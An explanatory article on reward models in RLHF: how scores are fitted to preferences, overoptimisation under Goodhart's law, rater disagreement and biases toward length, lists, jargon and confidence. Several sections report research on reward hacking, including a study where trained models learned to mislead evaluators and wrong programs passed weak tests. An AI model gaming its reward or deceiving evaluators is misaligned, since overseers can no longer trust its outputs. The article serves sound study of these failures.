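# Reward models as proxies for helpfulness and quality, and how optimising against them drifts from the target

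## What is a reward model, and how are its scores used?

A reward model is a program that reads a request and an answer and returns one number, meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers of AI assistants train reward models on human judgements, mostly about which of two answers is better. They then use the scores to pick the best of several answers from a language model, or to train the language model to write answers that score higher. This training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The score is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, so training can raise a language model's scores without improving its answers.

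### Why developers train a scorer

In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned high rewards. In a video game, the score provides the reward. Nobody knows how to write a similar scoring rule for a clear explanation or a tactful email. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted.

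Researchers long scored machine-written summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, but ROUGE tracks human judgement poorly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) optimised one set of summaries for ROUGE and another for a learned reward model, and people judged the second set better.

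Training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to rate in full. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked for human judgements on less than 1% of their system's behaviour, fitted a reward function to those judgements, and used it to rate the rest. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

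People also often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Some tasks don't need a learned scorer. A program can check a final answer in mathematics or run code against tests, and developers now do a good deal of training on such verifiable rewards. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this as one of three parts of current practice, alongside imitating good examples and tuning on human preferences. But an automatic checker measures little besides correctness. Developers still need a way to judge helpfulness, tone and style, and a reward model is the usual inexpensive choice.

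### From sampled answers to a trained assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the standard pipeline to build a real assistant, InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that hired labellers had written to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model already followed instructions to some degree, and it served as the reference policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever produces the behaviour, here the language model).

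Next, labellers from a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine sampled answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

The team then built the reward model from a language model with 6 billion parameters. They replaced the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number, and trained the whole model to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number.

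Last, the team optimised the policy. The policy wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, which had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. The scores were useful for training, since labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

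Developers usually repeat these steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as a process in which teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models. How often they do so matters because a reward model is trained only on the kinds of answers that were available when people made the comparisons. In the InstructGPT project, most comparisons were between answers from policies that had not yet been optimised against a reward model.

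### What a score means

To fit scores to comparisons, developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of them start from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. If answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt have scores $r_a$ and $r_b$, then

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_a - r_b))}$$

Chess ratings work on the same principle: the difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of who will win. Training consists of adjusting the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

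$$-\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$$

averaged over all the pairs in the data. Some values:

| Score gap, $r_a - r_b$ | Predicted chance that people prefer $a$ | Loss if the labeller chose $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

The loss is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong preference. When it confidently predicts the right one, the loss is already small, and widening the gap between the scores barely reduces it. If 73% of labellers prefer $a$ to $b$, the loss for that pair is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1. The gap therefore reflects how reliably people choose one answer over the other, rather than how much better it is. A small flaw that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious flaw that half the labellers miss.

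The formula also simplifies how people behave. Under it, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between the scores grows, but real raters sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the human answered at random.

Only the difference $r_a - r_b$ enters the formula, so a score has no absolute meaning. If two answers to a prompt score 4 and 3, adding 100 to both gives 104 and 103. The gap is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%, so both versions have the same training loss. Since labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant could even be 100 for one prompt and −7 for the next. If an answer to a tax question scores 6 and a poem written for another prompt scores 2, we therefore can't conclude from the scores that the tax answer is better.

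Developers choose the zero point of the scores for convenience. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the labellers' own written answers averaged 0. The shift doesn't affect the main uses of the scores, because adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt keeps the answers in the same order and changes every policy's average reward by the same amount.

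### Three uses of preference data

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from a fixed policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing on a single question. Rejection sampling selects answers in a similar way, then fine-tunes the policy on them. Both methods depend on the highest-scoring answers being good, but choosing by score tends to pick answers that the reward model has overrated.

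Reinforcement learning changes the policy instead, as in the InstructGPT pipeline. Developers rarely maximise the score alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference})$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each possible answer, we take the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

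Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each of them 50% of the time. After training, the policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. The divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

The divergence would be 0 if the policy had not changed, and 0.69 nats if it always gave A. If the reference policy had given A only 1% of the time and the trained policy always gave it, the divergence would be 4.6 nats. The penalty therefore strongly discourages moving probability onto answers that the reference policy almost never produced.

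Researchers also use KL divergence to measure how much optimisation has taken place, including in best-of-n, which changes no weights. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ for best-of-n, which gives 1.8 nats for the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL divergence is of little use for comparing the amount of optimisation across different methods.

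The third use skips the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, rests on a piece of algebra that Liu and colleagues set out step by step. For any reward function $r$, the policy that does best on the penalised objective above has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

The new probability of an answer $y$ is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, divided by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-answer example, if A scores 2 points above B and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy gives A 88% of the time. Halving $\beta$ raises that to 98%.

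The equation also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

and $Z$ depends only on the prompt. It is one more constant added to every score, so it vanishes from the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a prediction of human preferences written entirely in terms of the policy's own probabilities, and developers can train the policy on the comparisons directly, with the same loss as before. A policy that has moved from 50–50 to 90–10 behaves as if A had a reward 2.2β higher than B.

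DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, but it still optimises a proxy. Its reward is implicit in the policy and comes from the same limited set of comparisons. Lambert counts direct methods among those that remain prone to over-optimisation.

### True quality, labels, proxy and gold

Much confusion about reward models comes from treating four different quantities as the same. The first is true quality, which is what the designers want the score to reflect, such as whether the answer helped the person who asked. No one observes true quality directly.

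A human label is one person's choice between two answers. It is evidence of true quality, but the labeller may misunderstand the request. The InstructGPT labellers had not written most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they could misread what the user intended. These labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Labels can also be consistent but wrong. Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers in an earlier project gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. The researchers then gave labellers detailed instructions and constant feedback, and got them to agree with researchers 77% of the time. This left little room for improvement, since researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

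The proxy reward is the score that training or selection increases. It is a prediction of labels, which are themselves an indirect measure of quality. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time. That is about as well as one labeller predicts another, at least on the kinds of answers in the data.

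Gold reward, a stand-in for true quality, exists only in experiments. Researchers need a great many quality judgements to see whether a rising proxy score brings better answers, and human judgements cost too much. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model in place of humans and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and optimised against the proxies. This makes drift cheap to measure, but it assumes away part of the problem. Because the gold model both defines quality and supplies the labels, the labels contain no noise or errors from misread requests. The experiment can therefore show how far a proxy drifts from its labels, but not how far those labels were from true quality.

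### Two ways for the score to mislead

This worry predates machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". His observation is now known as Goodhart's law, in the form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the law with wedding rings. Ring sales may forecast births, but if a government restricts ring sales to slow population growth, couples will have children anyway.

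For reward models, the law covers two different failures. Suppose a trained policy's answers score 2 points higher than the reference policy's. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people should prefer the trained policy's answers about 88% of the time. If they prefer them only 65% of the time, true quality has risen, but by less than the score difference implies. If they prefer them 40% of the time, training has lowered true quality. Overoptimisation is the regime in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

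Further optimisation still helps when quality is rising more slowly than the score, though a developer who trusts the score will overestimate the improvement. If quality is falling, the developer should have stopped earlier. A widening gap between score and quality isn't evidence of a fall, because the gap can widen steadily while both go up. Gao and colleagues found both patterns. Gold reward, their measure of true quality, first rose more slowly than the proxy and then declined. They also showed that the simplest kind of scoring error, bell-curve noise unrelated to quality, can produce only the lag, so the decline needs some further explanation.

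Reward hacking, a related term, means that the policy gains proxy reward through the scorer's errors rather than through better answers. Overfitting is a different problem, in which the reward model memorises its training comparisons and does badly on new ones of the same kind. A test on held-out comparisons will reveal overfitting but can miss overoptimisation. As Liu and colleagues explain, an optimised policy may produce answers that were rare or absent in the original data, and a reward model that does well on every held-out pair can still be badly wrong about those answers.

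## How much of helpfulness and quality can one score capture?

Even if a reward model could perfectly predict which of two answers its raters would choose, however unusual the answers, its scores would still leave out part of what users need. Each choice reduces several qualities of the answers to a single verdict, and training combines the choices of people who want different things. Raters also sometimes pick the worse answer, and their mistakes often have the same causes.

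### Several qualities, one verdict

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, has published datasets in which people rated several qualities of each answer separately. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 raters in the US scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness was the overall judgement. Correctness meant that the answer included all the relevant facts and no errors, and coherence meant that it was consistent and clear. Complexity reflected whether writing the answer took expert knowledge, and verbosity reflected how much detail it contained. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings on the same attributes for 21,362 answers, mostly from stronger models, with at least three raters for each.

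| Attribute | Average, 2023 | Average, 2024 | Correlation with helpfulness, 2023 | Correlation with helpfulness, 2024 | Rater agreement, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 | 2.87 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 2.96 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 1.44 | 1.70 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 | 2.00 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

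The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one rating that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. In the 2024 data, correctness accounts for 89% of the variation in helpfulness and coherence for 25%. Even the 25% overstates how much we can learn about coherence from a helpfulness rating, because correct answers also tend to be coherent. In the 2023 data, correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness, and Wang and colleagues report that all four attributes together account for 73.0%. So once we know how correct an answer is, we can learn almost nothing more about its coherence from its helpfulness rating.

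People may still care about coherence. Nearly all new cars have working brakes, so brakes explain little about which new car people buy. Likewise, the average coherence rating in 2024 was 3.64 out of 4, and few answers were incoherent enough for it to matter. A reward model fitted to such data has few incoherent answers to learn from, which is a risk because later training may produce some.

The coherence ratings are also not very reliable. The table reports rater agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Coherence reached only 0.43, even after the team and its contractor discarded about half of all ratings. Kappa tends to be low when almost every answer deserves a similar mark, so raters may well agree that most answers are coherent, but they can't reliably say which are more coherent than others.

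A combined score can also let a strength make up for a weakness when a user would not. Suppose an answer's quality is the lower of its marks for correctness and coherence, each from 1 to 5, because readers can't use a correct answer that they can't follow or a clear answer that is wrong. If the score is the average of the two marks, an answer with 5 for correctness and 2 for coherence scores 3.5, and an answer with 3 for both scores 3. The first answer gets the higher score, even though its quality is 2 and the second's is 3.

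Changing the weights doesn't solve this. The (5, 2) answer scores higher than the (3, 3) answer whenever correctness has more than a third of the weight, and a (2, 5) answer does whenever coherence has more than a third. Since the weights add up to 1, at least one of the lopsided answers always scores higher than (3, 3).

A reward model that is a neural network could learn to score answers by their weaker quality instead of a weighted average, but it would need examples that the two rules rank differently. If every answer has full marks for coherence, the lower mark is always the one for correctness, and the average varies only with correctness, so both rules rank the answers identically. The 2024 data comes close to this case, so a reward model could fit it well and still learn the wrong rule for incoherent answers.

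### Pooling people who disagree

Some information disappears even if every rater judges perfectly. Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these choices best when it predicts a 60% chance of A, which requires A's score to be higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

If A is worth 1 unit of benefit to each of the 60% who prefer it, and B is worth 5 units to each of the 40% who prefer B, then B is better on average by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units. The score gap would still be 0.41 in favour of A if the benefits were swapped, or if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose A 60% of the time.

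*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the ratings but isn't part of the reward model's input. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot for high-school students. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but knowing about the grant could make the difference in whether a low-income student can afford college. The reward model receives the question and the answer but not the student's income, so training on everyone's feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less.

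The same paper proves how the Bradley–Terry fit pools preferences. The fit ranks answers by how often, on average, each one beats the others, assuming unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair of answers, and a scorer that can assign any scores. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, and it can have odd results. If 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A, the fit ranks B first even though most raters prefer A.

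| Answer | Share who prefer it to A | Share who prefer it to B | Share who prefer it to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would have won. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers they were compared with. Raters can also misreport their preferences to get the result they want. If the 60% said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

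Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled scores generally rank answers by their average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer. Pooling can distort the ranking when hidden context matters far more for some answers than for others, as with the Pell Grant. No method that uses only comparisons can recover the average benefit in every such case, even with unlimited data. But average benefit isn't always the right target. A system that gave more weight to stronger feelings could end up serving the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

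The team also tested real reward models on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The reward model's input doesn't include which criterion the rater used. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which are written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of these prompts. Training only on the harmlessness choices cut this to 4%, but that model did no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts. A model trained on both kinds of choice scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the jailbreaks.

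Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a reward model to output a spread of possible scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the bottom of the spread. This reduced the figure from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. A wide spread indicates that raters would disagree about an answer, which a single score can't show. The experiment measured only how the reward models ranked existing answers, and didn't include training a chatbot on the scores.

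Scorers often lack information about who is asking. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs an answer that meets a particular user's needs with one written to ignore them. The best scorer tested, the general-purpose model Gemini 3 Flash, picked the suitable answer at most 76% of the time. In the main test the scorers received no information about the user, so they could beat chance only if suitable answers also tended to be better in general. Human checkers did find them somewhat better, rating them about 4.9 out of 5 for general helpfulness, against 4.4 for the unsuitable ones. The 76% therefore partly reflects how far one person's needs overlap with everyone else's.

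### How much raters agree

The reward model that Ouyang and colleagues built for InstructGPT in 2022 predicted labellers' choices almost as often (72%) as labellers agreed with one another (73%). Whether it had learned nearly everything there was to learn depends on how the labellers' disagreements were distributed.

Suppose raters split 84 to 16 on every pair of answers. Two raters picked at random will agree 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73% of the time. A scorer that always favours the majority's choice would match 84% of individual choices, so a reward model at 72% could still improve by up to 12 percentage points. Now suppose raters are unanimous on about 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two raters would still agree 73% of the time, but no scorer could match more than 73% of individual choices.

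Some disagreement is noise that averaging removes. In their 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that single labellers agreed with the researchers' own choices 72% of the time. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement to 77%.

Reported agreement is much higher in more recent datasets. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They recruited people with relevant degrees for science questions and software engineers for code, and had three to five people judge each pair on a scale from −3 to 3. They kept the three ratings that were closest together, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points. The 0.89 therefore measures agreement among the ratings they kept, not how often people agree about answers in general.

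In the 2024 project, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after the team clarified the guidelines, kept the three closest ratings for each answer and had unreliable raters removed. It reached 0.79 after they dropped the answers that people still disagreed about most. Clearer guidelines reduce misunderstandings, but dropping disputed answers may also remove cases in which users want different things. It may not improve the reward model either, since Stiennon and colleagues found that most of their attempts to filter labels made theirs less accurate.

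The reward models trained on the 2025 data chose the answer marked as better 82.4% of the time on one benchmark and 73.7% on another. These benchmarks have their own answer keys, so the figures aren't comparable with the 72% from 2022.

The scale from −3 to 3 also captures some information about how strongly a rater prefers one answer, which a simple choice between the two loses. But people use such scales differently, so one person's "much better" may not mean the same as another's. Raters from one contractor mostly judged one answer "better" than the other, while the multilingual raters, who worked for a different contractor, mostly gave milder ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained people to use the scale differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, which made the answers closer in quality.

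### Errors that raters share

Collecting more ratings averages out random mistakes, but it only helps a reward model to reproduce the mistakes that raters share. Well-known examples are raters' liking for long, flattering or confidently worded answers.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 outputs from 1 to 5, and a separate group check the same outputs for ten kinds of error. Most of the outputs came from language models, and the rest were human-written references. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and much more than factual errors or misstatements of the request did.

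The researchers then instructed the language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and checked 300 of the answers themselves. When the models had no instruction about tone, crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.3% of the answers and the researchers in 20.3%. For authoritative answers the figures were 2.2% and 24.6%, and for cautious ones 7.1% and 12.5%. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each style, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% means little, but the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is far too large to dismiss as a result of the small sample. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. A reward model that predicted these ratings perfectly would tend to reward confident errors.

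Separate ratings don't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt. The raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also rated it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. A bad overall impression had affected the specific ratings. A similar effect may have inflated the correlations in the HelpSteer data, where the same person gave all five ratings for an answer.

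Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes people misjudge a model's output more often. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a small model wrote programs. The team hired 35 people to judge the arguments. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each argument. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They could run the code and had ten minutes for each program. The evaluators earned more when they judged correctly.

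| Task | Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so most of the added approval went to wrong ones. The programming task used no learned reward model. The students usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the team imitated them by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. The students' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with this crude reward and only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote.

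Later work disputes how typical this training was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the team's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025). In the question task, the reward models never received the passage, and the policy received so little of it that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. Training could therefore make the arguments more persuasive but hardly make the answers more accurate.

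Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, this time supplying the full passages and having a newer language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study.

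Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, arguing that popular training software often cuts off long texts and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either. The human results still hold for the models the team trained, since people did accept more of those models' wrong answers. But the critique seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF would have the same effect, because a reward model that isn't given the passage can't reward an answer for agreeing with it, however careful the raters were.

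### The case for a single score

Developers keep using one score because best-of-$n$ selection has to return one answer and reinforcement learning has to make each answer more or less probable. If one answer is more correct and another is clearer, separate ratings don't settle which to prefer until someone decides how much clarity is worth a given loss of correctness.

The HelpSteer2 project illustrates this. Its reward model outputs five numbers, but to train policies the team combined three of them:

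$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

Wang and colleagues picked the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on a public benchmark. With these weights, an answer with 4 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 0 for coherence scores 5.8, while an answer with 3 for all three scores 5.7. Raters would rarely give an incoherent answer full marks for helpfulness, but a reward model might, and the weights would not correct the error.

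Training on a single overall judgement can also improve qualities that nobody rewards separately. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks restricted to information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of that improvement may have come from the human-written answers used earlier in training. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had, so the reward model had learned more than the tastes of a few individuals. Still, Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

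The evidence that separate ratings produce more accurate reward models is mixed. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model on several datasets and tested each version on one benchmark. Training on the 2024 ratings gave 88.8% accuracy, compared with 73.9% for Anthropic's simple choices. But training on the 2023 ratings, which cover the same five attributes, gave only 66.1%. Better answers and more careful rating probably mattered more than the number of attributes.

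A clearer advantage of separate ratings is that developers can reweight them without collecting new data. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the HelpSteer2 attributes this way to define many preference targets instead of one fixed combination. The same ratings can then serve both a user who wants brief answers and one who wants detailed answers.

Instead of using a weighted sum, developers could also reject any answer whose coherence falls below a minimum, however correct it is. That would prevent the (5, 2) answer from beating the (3, 3) answer. But it would work only if the reward model could reliably detect incoherent answers, and the HelpSteer datasets contain few of them to train it on.

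## Which traits do reward models over-reward, and what has that done to real assistants?

Raters' shared mistakes are one source of bias in reward models, and training can add others. If a trait usually accompanies good answers in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward the trait itself, even when it doesn't help the reader. Researchers have measured this effect for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness, confidence and agreement with the user. OpenAI has also described two cases where rewards appear to have given ChatGPT unintended habits.

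### How a reward model learns a shortcut

Suppose raters always choose the answer with more useful facts, and the longer answer has more of them in 80% of the pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that could detect only length would fit these choices best by scoring the longer answer about 1.4 points higher. It would predict 80% of the choices correctly. But padding an answer with repetition would raise its score as much as adding facts, even though raters would see no improvement from the padding.

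Real reward models read the whole text, so they can detect useful facts to some extent. Training would give length no credit if they detected these facts perfectly, but when they miss some, length still helps predict which answer people chose, so it gets part of the credit. Reward models are therefore most likely to rely on a trait that accompanies quality, such as length, when quality is hard to judge and the trait is easy to detect.

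In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) saw signs of this while training reward models on three public datasets. They tracked the gap between the scores of the two answers in each training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually scored higher, and in the great majority of confident mistakes, the shorter answer was the one labelled better. They suggest that a small set of "easy" pairs, in which the longer answer was also the preferred one, had an outsized influence on training.

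Some biases come from the language model a reward model is built on rather than from the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma language models. The two groups' scores favoured different values, and the researchers traced the differences back to the original language models. Similar differences appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of the data.

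### Length

In all three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer answer was preferred somewhat more than half the time. Training a policy against reward models trained on this data made its answers much longer. Lengths below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Average length before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
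|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | Human raters | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | Users' upvotes | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversations) | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

For the last column, the team sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bands. That estimate is uncertain because the trained policy wrote few answers as short as the original ones. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together and raised the within-band share of the gain to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

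The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting policy's answers to the starting policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the reward model. On the other two datasets, the length formula did slightly better than the reward model (59% against 58%, and 64% against 63%).

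The simulated judges were language models, which may themselves favour long answers. But when the team drew eight answers from the starting policy and kept the longest, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time on WebGPT, although these answers were longer than those from the length-trained policy. So length alone did not determine the judges' preferences. The comparison suggests that these reward models contributed little that a crude length rule could not.

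Balancing the preference data by length didn't reliably remove the length bias. On WebGPT, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so the model had probably relied heavily on length. On RLCD, balancing lowered the correlation between length and score only from 0.67 to 0.62.

These were small models by today's standards, and developers have since curated their training data to counter the preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led the public benchmark RewardBench 2. They took a set of school maths problems and, for each one, compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, one concise and one padded. The wrong and concise answers averaged about 180 words and the padded ones 477. A scorer with no length bias would rank the concise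 and padded answers above the wrong one equally often.

The oldest of the five reward models scored a correct answer above a wrong one much more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and more often scored a correct answer below a wrong one when the correct answer was padded. Developers therefore can't assume that a reward model overrates long answers, and correcting for length without first measuring the bias could make the bias worse. A correction can also replace the length bias with another problem. When Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised length during training in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

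### Lists, jargon, vagueness and confidence

If long answers get high scores, it may be because they are better answers. To separate a trait from the quality that accompanies it, researchers can compare two versions of an answer that differ mainly in that trait. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five traits in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. For each trait, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to add the trait, for example by turning prose into a list. They then had the model rewrite the result to remove the trait, and compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both.

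The team scored the pairs with four reward models trained on the same preference dataset, and asked three people to judge each pair.

| Trait added | Reward models favoured the version with the trait | People favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60% | 34% |
| Jargon | 48% | 21% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | far less often |
| List structure | about 90% | about as often |
| Agreement with the user | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

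The human figures are needed to tell which of the reward models' preferences are errors. The reward models were almost neutral about jargon, at 48%, but people disliked it, so the models scored it much too generously. Their strong preference for list structure matched people's, so it was not an error by this standard.

Reward models can match people's overall rate of preferring a trait and still differ from them on individual pairs. For agreement with the user, the reward models and the human majority differed on about 41% of the pairs. Random choices would differ on 50%, so the reward models were not much better than chance at identifying the cases in which people liked agreement. The samples are small, and three of the researchers supplied the human judgements on vagueness because the questions were technical.

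Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a cause in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers was a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that learned nothing else would give lists an extra 0.64 points and jargon an extra 0.18. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between having more of a trait and winning averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. This fits the shortcut explanation, in which training turns a mild preference in the data into a stronger one in the model. Fine-tuning on extra pairs in which the answer with the trait lost weakened the preferences, which suggests that the data is part of the cause.

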